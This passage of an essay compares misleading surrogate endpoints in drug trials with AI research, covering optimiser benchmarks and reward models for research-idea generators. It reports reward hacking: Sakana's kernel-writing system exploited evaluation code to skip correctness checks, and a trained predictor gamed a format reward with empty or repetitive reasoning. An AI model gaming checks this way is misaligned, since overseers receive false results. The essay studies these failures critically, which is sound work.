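*High-Density Lipoprotein* also gives a reason to doubt that side effects caused the whole failure. Under the original hypothesis, the fall in LDL should have cut mortality by 25% and the rise in HDL should have cut it by 75%, for a combined relative risk of $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$. The observed relative risk for cardiovascular events was 1.25, so side effects would have had to multiply the risk by nearly seven. It is hard to believe that a 5 mm Hg rise in blood pressure could have had so large an effect.

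A better explanation is that torcetrapib's effect on cholesterol had no benefit. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues tested evacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor that improved cholesterol readings. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib had had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo, so $a \times b$ was close to zero. If the same was true of torcetrapib, a modest direct effect would have been enough to cause the harm. In that case, torcetrapib is not a clean example of the surrogate paradox, because raising HDL may not protect anyone.

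### Fluoride and venetoclax

Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and doctors came to use it widely for osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial in which Riggs and colleagues randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures to fluoride or placebo and followed them for four years. All the women also took calcium, according to DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*.

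Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. The women taking it had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The difference in vertebral fractures is weak evidence of harm. Each group had only about 100 women, so many had several fractures, and a few women could account for the gap of 27. The threefold difference in other fractures is harder to attribute to chance (P = 0.01).

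Riggs and colleagues concluded that fluoride had made the women's bones brittle. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, not how well it resists breaking. Brittleness is the natural explanation when bones become denser and break more often, though fracture counts alone can't rule out others, such as more falls. The harm to the women is therefore better established than the mechanism.

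Venetoclax is a cancer drug that blocks a protein some cancer cells need to stay alive. In the BELLINI trial, investigators gave venetoclax or a placebo, along with two standard drugs, to 291 patients whose multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) had come back or resisted treatment. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer advances or the patient dies. Its median was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 with placebo. In March 2019 the FDA warned doctors that 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%). Progression-free survival was longer with venetoclax even though the measure includes deaths, because far more patients had their cancer advance than died.

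Infections probably explain some of the extra deaths on venetoclax. Eight patients taking the drug died of infections during treatment, and none on placebo did. At the placebo group's death rate, about 22 of the 194 venetoclax patients would have died. About 19 more than that died, and infections account for fewer than half of these extra deaths.

### Sakana AI's GPU kernels

A change to software can likewise improve its measured score while damaging something nobody measures. A change to a language model's training may lower its error by putting the words it is supposed to predict into its input, and a change that speeds up a program may make its answers wrong.

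In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. An evolutionary search then tried to make each kernel faster. The models proposed four new versions at a time, and the software ran them, compared their output with PyTorch's and timed them. It then showed the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round. These test results guided the search much as an execution reward guides training, although the researchers did not retrain the models.

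They ran the system on 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. It produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times, and a few kernels were at least 50 times as fast. The company also claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted this claim.

When other people tried the kernels, one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Another, who goes by main_horse on X, helped to show that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers.

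Sakana admitted this within days, but its correction was incomplete. The revised report says the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases", while the company's public statement, as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), says "a number of cases". The revised report's abstract still gives the 186 tasks, the median of 1.52 and the 50-fold speed-ups.

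Lange, Sun and colleagues published a fuller correction in September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with flaws that a kernel could exploit. Their lists of flawed tasks contain 88 of the 200. The new run used different language models, and they reported an average rather than the median used in February, so the results don't show what the February figures should have been.

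Some of the largest speed-ups came from correct kernels on badly designed tasks. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row by one number, but the benchmark's PyTorch version did not do this, and a kernel that did was 51 times as fast. In another task, a 3D convolution ended in a step that always returns 1, so the answer did not depend on the input. A kernel that wrote the 1 directly was 124 times as fast. The February report had given diagonal matrix multiplication and fused 3D convolutions as its examples of 50-fold gains.

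Torcetrapib really did raise HDL, whereas the memory exploit produced a false speed reading, because the kernel hadn't done its calculation. The September paper also contains a closer parallel to a drug's side effect. Lange and colleagues had tuned each kernel on a single input size, and when they tried other sizes, the kernels for two simple operations performed worse. The original timings were accurate, but they didn't measure the tuning's effect on performance at other sizes. A third kernel, for a more complex operation, kept its advantage.

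Researchers no longer trust the published Sakana kernels without checking them. For example, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 problems that took the fastest supposedly correct Sakana kernel for each problem, reviewed it for cheating, and moved to the next fastest if it failed.

### Measuring more side effects

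The obvious remedy is to measure more of what a treatment does. Each new measurement moves part of the direct effect into a term of its own:

$$\text{total effect} = ab + a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + d'$$

A trial can measure each $a_i$, the treatment's effect on side measurement $i$. To interpret $a_i$, researchers also have to know $b_i$, how much a change in that measurement affects the final outcome. Even then, $d'$ still contains the effects through every route that nobody thought to measure.

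Torcetrapib shows that measuring a side effect isn't enough. Its effect on blood pressure was known early in its development. Williams and colleagues later entered blood pressure and cholesterol readings from ILLUMINATE patients into the Framingham score, a standard formula for cardiovascular risk. After three months on torcetrapib, the average predicted risk had fallen from 6.1% to 4.6%, while it had hardly changed in the comparison group. The formula included blood pressure but still predicted a benefit, because it counted the change in cholesterol as a large reduction in risk.

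They proposed measuring as much as possible. They tested stored blood from 494 of the patients for 1,129 proteins, of which 986 gave usable results, and found that torcetrapib had changed 200 of those within three months. A risk score based on nine proteins, which they had developed earlier in other patients, rose by 1.08 percentage points relative to the comparison group, close to the actual 1.2-point increase in cardiovascular events. The blood samples were taken long before the trial stopped.

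The match is less impressive than it looks because, by design, about half of the patients in this analysis went on to have a cardiovascular event or die. The great majority of ILLUMINATE patients did neither, and among such patients in the analysis, the score rose by only 0.52 points relative to the comparison group. The analysis was also retrospective and covered a single drug already known to be harmful, so it can't show how often the score would wrongly indicate harm. SomaLogic, which ran the protein tests, paid for the work and employed several of the researchers. Still, C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation, gave no warning, so this is decent evidence that a broad survey can pick up harm that a few chosen measurements miss.

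Even a broad survey is limited to what its instruments can detect. Blood proteins might not have revealed brittle bones, for example. In BELLINI, counting serious side effects would not have revealed the harm, since they were about equally common on venetoclax (48%) and placebo (50%).

Before the exploit came to light, Sakana's researchers had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the test. Afterward they closed the loophole in the evaluation code, and by September they were describing flaws in the tasks. They also added language models that screened each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73% respectively. Such screens can miss errors that their designers did not anticipate.

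Testing under new conditions depends less on guessing the fault in advance. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a held-out set of realistic tasks to evaluate code written by AI agents. The user who timed Sakana's kernel did not need to suspect a memory exploit to see that the kernel was slow.

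## Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and the CAST drugs slowed conduction, so in both cases researchers had a side effect to suspect. But a surrogate can mislead even when the treatment has no side effects and the surrogate predicts the outcome very well. This matters for idea generators because researchers have built models that predict which research ideas will succeed and have proposed using the predictions as rewards.

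### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate makes the final outcome better, yet the treatment makes the final outcome worse. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, put this in symbols, with $T$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome:

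$$ACE(T \to S) > 0, \quad ACE(S \to Y) > 0, \quad ACE(T \to Y) < 0$$

The average causal effect (ACE) of a treatment is the difference between the average result if everybody received it and the average result if nobody did. The ACE of a surrogate is the difference researchers would see if they could set the surrogate to a good value in everybody rather than a bad one. They usually can't do that, so they know only that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. A looser definition of the paradox requires only this association, so it includes cases where the surrogate has no effect on the outcome.

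The statistician Tyler VanderWeele showed in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) that the paradox, in this looser form, requires at least one of three conditions:

- The treatment has a direct effect on the outcome that works against its effect through the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome have a common cause, so their association overstates what changing the surrogate would do.
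- The treatment fails to improve the surrogate in some of the people whose health depends on it.

### Improving the surrogate in the wrong patients

Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by one unit in 60% of patients, but the surrogate makes no difference to their health. In the other 40%, it lowers the surrogate by one unit, and each unit of the surrogate adds one unit of health.

| | 60% of patients | 40% of patients | Average |
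|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment's effect on the surrogate | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Effect of one unit of the surrogate on health | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Treatment's effect on health | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |

The treatment improves the surrogate on average, and the surrogate improves health on average. Multiplying these two average effects gives a small predicted benefit of 0.08, but the treatment does harm. All of the harm comes from the treatment's effect on the surrogate, not from a side effect.

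The equation $a \times b + d$ fails in this case because it assumes that a unit of the surrogate is worth the same to everybody. If patient $i$ has an effect $a_i$ on the surrogate and gains $b_i$ from each unit, the average total effect is

$$\bar{a}\,\bar{b} + \text{Cov}(a_i, b_i) + d$$

The covariance is negative when the treatment raises the surrogate least in the patients who most need it raised. Here it is −0.48, and $0.08 - 0.48 = -0.40$. A trial that measured only the surrogate would correctly report a gain of 0.2, however many patients it enrolled. Its investigators might notice that the surrogate had fallen in some patients, but they would not know that these were the patients for whom it mattered.

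Chen and colleagues gave a similar example about an antiarrhythmic drug, with invented probabilities that Yin and colleagues reproduce. In 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of suppressing the arrhythmia from 2% to 99%, but suppression barely helps them, raising the chance of a good outcome from 98% to 99%. In the other 30%, suppression raises that chance from 0 to 98%, and the drug makes suppression less likely, at 79% instead of 98%. Overall, the drug increases suppression by 62 percentage points and suppression improves the chance of a good outcome by 30 points, yet the drug lowers that chance by 4.9 points. (These numbers have nothing to do with the results of CAST.)

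Knowing that improving a surrogate helps on average is therefore not enough. Yin and colleagues calculated how large an average benefit is enough to rule out the paradox when the surrogate and outcome are both yes-or-no measurements and the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. One sufficient condition is that the benefit exceeds the share of treated patients whose surrogate is still bad plus the share of untreated patients with both a good surrogate and a good outcome. In the antiarrhythmic example, these shares are 7.0% and 30.2%, so the benefit would have to exceed 37.2 percentage points to meet this condition, but it is 30.1.

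An idea generator could have the same problem across research topics. Training might raise its average reward in small experiments by improving its ideas on topics where small-scale gains disappear in large models, while making its ideas worse on topics where the gains last. Engineers could look at the scores for each topic, but they would also need full-scale results to know on which topics the gains last.

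### Perfect correlation within each group

Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, used a simple graph to show that even a perfect correlation with the true outcome does not make a surrogate safe.

One graph plots the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the final outcome on the vertical axis, with one straight line for treated patients and another for untreated patients. Every patient lies exactly on their group's line. Suppose the surrogate is the size of a growth and the outcome is the damage it later does. Among untreated patients, damage equals size, and the average size is 10. Among treated patients, damage is twice the size, and the average size is 8. The correlation within each group is exactly 1, and the treatment reduces the average size by a fifth, but it raises the average damage from 10 to 16.

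The correlation describes how damage varies with the size of the growth along one line, but the treatment has moved patients to a different line. If the two lines were the same, which is the main condition in one formal test of a surrogate, a smaller growth would always mean less damage. Investigators could also use a surrogate with two different lines if earlier trials let them predict both accurately, but Baker and Kramer thought this was seldom possible.

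The slope can change because a surrogate often combines things that carry different risks. Two trials had found that aspirin reduces the number of people with adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Baker and Kramer supposed that some adenomas are dangerous and others harmless. If aspirin prevented only the harmless ones, people would have fewer adenomas but just as many cancers. For cancers to increase, aspirin would also have to make dangerous adenomas more common or more likely to progress.

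They pointed to the prostate cancer trial of finasteride as an example of a changing mix. Fewer men on finasteride than on placebo had prostate cancer, but a larger proportion of the cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to kill, so deaths could have risen even as cancers fell. Goodman and colleagues later followed up the men and, in *Long-Term Effects of Finasteride on Prostate Cancer Mortality* (2019), reported 42 deaths from prostate cancer in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. The feared increase in deaths did not happen, but nobody could have known that from the number of cancers.

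Baker and Kramer concluded that investigators should not rely on a surrogate supported only by correlation, even in preliminary trials. That seems too strict for trials that only screen drugs, where even a weak surrogate can be better than choosing at random.

### HDL cholesterol and the niacin trials

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, but they also tend to smoke less, exercise more and weigh less. These differences could raise HDL and separately protect the heart. If so, raising HDL with a drug would not affect the causes of heart attacks.

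Genetic studies can check this. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises HDL and does little else works somewhat like a lifelong trial. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) examined a variant whose carriers had about 5.5 mg/dL more HDL than other people and similar levels of other risk factors. Based on the usual association between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had a 13% lower risk, but their odds of a heart attack were almost the same as other people's (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

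The researchers then combined 14 genetic variants that affect HDL into a score. In observational data, a rise of one standard deviation in HDL was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. When the rise came from these variants, the odds were only 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 26% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The same method clearly showed that genes that raise LDL cholesterol also raise the odds of a heart attack, which makes it less likely that the method simply can't detect the effects of cholesterol.

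Researchers also tested niacin, a form of vitamin B3 that raises HDL. In the AIM-HIGH trial, which reported in 2011, 3,414 patients with cardiovascular disease took a statin with either niacin or placebo. Median HDL rose from 35 to 42 mg/dL on niacin, but 16.4% of those patients had a cardiovascular event, compared with 16.2% on placebo. HPS2-THRIVE, which reported in 2014, enrolled 25,673 patients and combined niacin with a drug that reduces flushing. Events occurred in 13.2% of patients on the combination and 13.7% on placebo. In both trials, the difference was within the range of chance. The combination also caused serious side effects, including new cases of diabetes.

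The niacin trials do not isolate the effect of HDL, because niacin also lowered LDL, which should have helped, and its side effects might have cancelled some of the benefit. But the genetic studies do not have these problems, and evacetrapib also raised HDL without preventing cardiovascular events. Together, these results make it likely that most of the association between HDL and heart attacks comes from factors that affect both. HDL can still help a doctor estimate a patient's risk, because a marker can predict a disease without causing it.

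### Patients whose arrhythmias were easy to suppress

The CAST trials provide another example of a common cause affecting both the surrogate and the outcome. The 1,778 patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than the 1,173 whose extra heartbeats were hard to suppress. Doctors could easily have mistaken this difference for a benefit of the drugs.

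Patients with easily suppressed arrhythmias were less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack. When the investigators adjusted for these and other recorded differences, the gap narrowed only to 34%. Ease of suppression therefore reflected something about the heart that wasn't in the usual records.

Encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate in CAST, even though treatment had suppressed extra heartbeats in every randomised patient. A doctor who prescribed encainide in 1988 and tracked the results could easily have credited the drug with helping, because patients whose extra beats disappeared would have done much better than the others. Suppression was a sign of a better prognosis, but that didn't make it a good reason to keep prescribing the drug.

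### Predicting which research ideas will work

A model that predicts research outcomes could supply an intermediate reward without anyone running an experiment. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) suggests training "proxy reward models" on the results of past research, then using them to rank ideas or train idea generators.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues built a predictor of this kind. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method did better on most of the tests in the paper. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and combined it with software that searched for relevant earlier papers. The combined system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct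 only if it was right both times, so independent random guesses would have scored 25%.

The comparison with human experts is less reliable. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 64.4% (29 pairs) and the majority vote of five experts on 48.9% (22 pairs). On 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already tested, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. Published papers leave out many ideas that failed, so a predictor may be less accurate on typical ideas.

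*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar 77.1% from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. The paper's 11,488 pairs came from public leaderboards, where researchers post their scores on a given test. GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the same task without special training.

Mule and colleagues compared methods from different papers on the same leaderboard, which makes common causes more likely. A newer method may win there because its developers started with a stronger underlying model, regardless of the idea's merits. Wen and colleagues paired methods only within a single paper, because results from different papers may also reflect different settings or data preparation.

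Mule and colleagues found signs that their models had learned to favour newer ideas. Nearly all the trained versions did better on the easiest pairs when the newer idea was the winner. One version sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The researchers suspect an imbalance in the data explains the bias, and argue that newer ideas often are better. That is a fair defence of using the model to forecast, but a model that generates ideas can make one sound recent without making it better.

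Wen and colleagues checked their system for shortcuts more thoroughly. They compared its accuracy when the newer idea won with its accuracy when the older one won, and did the same for longer and shorter descriptions. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas and had a language model suggest many more features to test. Accuracy changed little, though the system slightly preferred longer descriptions. These are good tests of how the system judges ideas that people have already written, but they can't cover every feature that a generator might come across while training on the system's scores.

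### Using the predictions as rewards

Suppose careful researchers describe their experimental settings in detail and also get better results. Half of past proposals were detailed, and 70% of these succeeded, compared with 40% of the others. A predictor that has learned this gives detailed proposals a 70% chance of success and the rest 40%, which is correct for past proposals. A generator trained on its predictions then learns to put detailed settings in every proposal. The average predicted chance of success rises from 55% to 70%. If the added detail doesn't improve the experiments, the real success rate stays at 55%.

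In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in medicine. A hospital might train a model to predict heart failure from electrocardiograms, then judge a treatment by whether it lowers the predicted risk. In the paper's simulations, the outcome depended equally on two hidden features of each patient, and the treatment changed only one of them. The models predicted the outcome from one measurement of each feature, and the researchers varied how noisy the measurements were.

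| Measurement of the feature the treatment changed | Measurement of the other feature | Variation in outcome explained | Error in the estimated treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy | Exact | 51% | −0.53 |
| Exact | Very noisy | 52% | −0.01 |
| Slightly noisy | Exact | 81% | −0.22 |

The simulation's equations imply a true effect of about 0.66. The model in the first row underestimated it by four-fifths, while the equally accurate model in the second row captured almost all of it. The model in the third row was the best predictor of the three but still underestimated the effect by a third. All three models got the direction right, but predictive accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well a model would measure the treatment's effect.

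Dean and colleagues also tested the method on data from breast cancer patients who had received anthracyclines or trastuzumab, both of which can damage the heart. They trained a model on electrocardiograms from patients who had taken neither. Its uncorrected predictions captured the harm from anthracyclines better than the harm from trastuzumab, which probably affects the heart differently. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because only 195 patients had taken trastuzumab and the researchers had to estimate the true effects from non-randomised comparisons.

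The method assumes what Dean and colleagues call surrogacy, which means that the relationship between the measurement and the outcome is the same after treatment as in the data used to train the model. Researchers can't check this without observing outcomes in treated patients. When a predictor supplies the reward for an idea generator, training the generator corresponds to the treatment. Training changes how proposals are written, so researchers can't tell from the predictor's accuracy on older proposals whether the same features are still associated with success.

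Another assumption, that new cases resemble those the model learned from, is easier to check. When Mule and colleagues tested their most accurate predictor, a small model, on pairs from other fields such as speech synthesis, its accuracy fell from 77% to 46%. GPT-5 also fell, from 61% to 46%, so the new pairs were probably harder in general, but the small model lost its entire lead over GPT-5.

Mule and colleagues also saw how readily reinforcement learning exploits a reward. They rewarded one version of their predictor for correct answers and for placing its reasoning in the required format. Partway through training, it stopped writing reasoning but still collected the format reward. When they penalized answers shorter than 600 characters, the predictor began repeating the same three or four sentences before each answer. Training first on examples of real reasoning prevented this in some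 versions.

Evidence about generators trained on outcome predictions is still thin. Wen and colleagues describe their system as a potential reward model, and Mule and colleagues say they have not measured how well theirs would work for generating ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) comes closer by training a generator with reinforcement learning on a learned reward for scientific impact. Three evaluator models rated this generator's ideas above those of the original model and a version trained only on examples. GPT-5.1, the strictest evaluator, also put it first by a clear margin.

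Because the evaluators agreed, it is less likely that the generator had merely learned the quirks of one reward model. But language models may be biased toward the same topics or ways of writing, and the evaluation gave weight to citations, which depend partly on fashion and on who wrote the paper. The ratings therefore don't show whether the ideas were better or just looked more like highly cited work. To find out, researchers would have to run experiments on ideas from the generator before and after training, and compare how many succeed.

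## Early results that fade, reverse or miss a benefit

Researchers measure a surrogate at one time, at one dose and, in AI research, at one scale. Even when the measurement is accurate and the treatment has no side effects, the result can mislead because the effect may be different a year later or in a bigger model. An early measurement can also miss a real benefit, either because it is taken too soon or because the treatment helps in a way the surrogate doesn't capture.

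### Gains that did not last

Zidovudine (AZT) was the first drug the FDA approved against HIV. It slows the loss of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. By the late 1980s, doctors wanted to know whether infected people should start it before they had symptoms. *Concorde* (1994) describes a double-blind trial of this question in 1,749 people in the UK, Ireland and France. Investigators randomly assigned 877 to start zidovudine at once and 872 to take a placebo. Those on placebo could switch to zidovudine if they developed AIDS or the milder illness that often precedes it, or if their CD4 counts stayed low and their doctor thought they needed treatment.

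Fleming and DeMets report that CD4 counts fell more slowly with immediate treatment than with deferred treatment. The average difference between the groups was 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre over three years of follow-up. But 175 people in the immediate group became ill or died, compared with 171 in the deferred group. Of these, 95 died in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group.

That difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, so the trial is poor evidence that early zidovudine increases the risk of death. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because a 95% confidence interval calculated from the illness and death counts runs from about 16% fewer events with early treatment to 23% more.

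One likely reason is that HIV becomes resistant to zidovudine when patients take it alone, so people who started early may have used up a benefit that the others could still get. Another is the trial's design, because people in the deferred group could start treatment later, and a low CD4 count was one of the reasons for starting it. Buyse and colleagues call this a surrogate-directed treatment change and warn that it can hide the link between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival, even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. Concorde therefore shows that a better CD4 count after early treatment was not a reason to expect longer life than with later treatment, but it doesn't show that CD4 cells are unimportant.

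*A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (1992) reports that, in an American trial of patients who already had symptoms, early treatment delayed AIDS but did not improve survival, and caused more anaemia, nausea and vomiting.

In 1996, Fleming and DeMets feared that the new protease inhibitors would disappoint in the same way, because they greatly reduced the amount of virus in the blood but only for a short time. This was too pessimistic. Once doctors combined these drugs with older ones, the virus stayed suppressed and AIDS deaths fell steeply. Nobody could have told from the first few weeks of readings whether a new HIV drug would disappoint or help reduce deaths.

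Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, in which the surrogate was tumour shrinkage. It compared the drug fluorouracil with and without leucovorin, which strengthens fluorouracil's effect. Tumours disappeared or shrank by at least half in 23% of patients given both drugs and 11% of those given fluorouracil alone, but survival was almost the same (relative risk 0.97).

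A doubled response rate sounds as though it should have had more effect, but it amounts to only 12 extra responses per 100 patients. Even if each of them had added six months of life, the average gain would have been

$$0.12 \times 6 \approx 0.7 \text{ months}$$

or about three weeks. Fleming and DeMets suggest that the gain was smaller still because few tumours disappeared completely, many of the responses may not have lasted, and the toxicity of the treatment may have shortened some lives. The meta-analysis can't show how much each of these contributed.

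A surrogate can also become less informative over time. Buyse and colleagues compare two analyses of progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer. The first covered 10 trials and 1,744 patients, from a time when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only treatments available after progression. Across those trials, treatment's effect on progression-free survival explained 98% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials and 16,762 patients, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suspect that better treatments after progression weakened the link. If a patient whose cancer advances early can now get another effective drug, delaying progression by a few months has less effect on how long she lives.

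### Benefits that the surrogate missed

Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, sometimes fatal infections because certain immune cells swallow bacteria but can't produce the superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen, needed to kill them. Researchers hoped that interferon-gamma, an immune signaling protein, would restore superoxide production, and they planned a trial to measure superoxide production and the killing of bacteria. The control group would have received placebo too briefly for the trial to compare infections.

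The investigators redesigned the trial before it began so that they could follow patients for longer and count serious infections. Fleming and DeMets report that interferon-gamma reduced these infections by 70% and had no detectable effect on either surrogate. The original trial would have measured both surrogates correctly and led doctors to discard an effective drug. Interferon-gamma evidently protects patients through a mechanism that does not involve either surrogate, as in diagram C of Fleming and DeMets.

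In heart failure, one surrogate was wrong in both directions. Milrinone makes a failing heart contract more forcefully, and early studies found that it improved the heart's output and patients' ability to exercise. But in PROMISE, a double-blind trial described by Fleming and DeMets, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo (P = 0.04).

Beta-blockers weaken the heart's contraction at first, and for years doctors considered them dangerous in heart failure. The ejection fraction, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out, can fall during the first days of treatment, but over several months it usually rises above its starting point. In the MERIT-HF trial, published in 1999, investigators randomly assigned 3,991 patients with heart failure to the beta-blocker metoprolol or to placebo, and doctors raised the dose gradually over several weeks.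 After about a year on average, 145 patients on metoprolol had died, compared with 217 on placebo, a reduction of about a third.

A trial that compared ejection fraction, a measure of the heart's pumping strength, after one week would probably have favoured milrinone over metoprolol. Ejection fraction did reflect the benefit of beta-blockers, but only after months, whereas superoxide did not reflect that of interferon-gamma. A Swedish group reported improvement in seven patients on beta-blockers in 1975, more than twenty years before large trials confirmed that the drugs worked.

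Early results have also missed benefits of cancer immunotherapy. In the CheckMate 057 trial, published in 2015, investigators randomly assigned 582 patients with advanced lung cancer to nivolumab, which helps immune cells attack tumours, or to the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. Median survival was 12.2 months with nivolumab and 9.4 with docetaxel, and the death rate was 27% lower with nivolumab. But median progression-free survival was shorter with nivolumab, 2.3 months against 4.2, and the difference on this measure over the whole trial could have been due to chance.

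Comparing medians explains much of this. By three months, the cancer had advanced or the patient had died in more than half of the nivolumab group and fewer than half of the docetaxel group. Nivolumab does nothing for many patients but works for a long time in a minority, and the median reflects little of that lasting benefit. After a year, 19% of patients on nivolumab were alive without progression, compared with 8% on docetaxel. Immune cells entering a tumour can also make it look bigger on a scan, although this is fairly uncommon. Venetoclax showed the opposite pattern in myeloma, where it delayed progression but more patients died.

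### Optimiser speed-ups in larger models

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters at each step of training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, which calculates the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, which is newer, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts them together. Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, and the inventors of several optimisers have claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW does.

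*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) checked such claims by comparing eleven optimisers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. An optimiser's speed-up is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) AdamW needs to reach a given error, divided by the number that optimiser needs. If AdamW needs 1.4 billion tokens and Muon needs 1 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.4.

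Part of the advantage claimed for new optimisers came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Comparisons with that recipe were therefore faulty measurements, whereas the CD4 counts in Concorde were accurate.

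The researchers then tuned every optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped. The best ones still beat AdamW, but their speed-up fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. On ten standard tests of the largest models, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%, so the remaining advantage in training did not lead to better test scores. An extrapolation from 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

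The largest models were tuned less thoroughly, so these results are weaker evidence of a small-scale gain that fades than they first appeared. A full search on those models would have taken too much compute, so Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller ones. AdamW was the only optimizer for which they checked the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that Muon's speed-up had faded because its settings had not been adjusted properly for model size. They worked out how the learning rate should change with a model's width and depth under each optimiser. They also made weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon's speed-up stayed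 near 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Small mistakes in the settings matter this much because error falls very slowly with computing power. If error $L$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, then a small change in error corresponds to

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in error is equivalent to a 40% difference in computation, so settings that raise an optimiser's error by about 2% could cancel a real speed-up of 1.4.

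*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 follow-up by some of the original researchers, also found that the fading was avoidable. It proposes a method called Hyperball that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. In many layers, only the direction of the matrix affects the model's output, and a given adjustment turns a larger matrix less. Weight decay normally limits the size indirectly, while Hyperball resets it after every step, so the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns.

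The speed-ups at roughly the same model size then look as follows.

| How the researchers set up Muon | Parameters | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Settings predicted from smaller models (Wen, Hall and colleagues) | 1.2 billion | 1.1 |
| Learning rate and weight decay scaled by a rule that suits AdamW (Qiu and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | below 1.1 |
| Both scaled by the new rules (Qiu and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |
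| Hyperball (Wen, Dang and colleagues) | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

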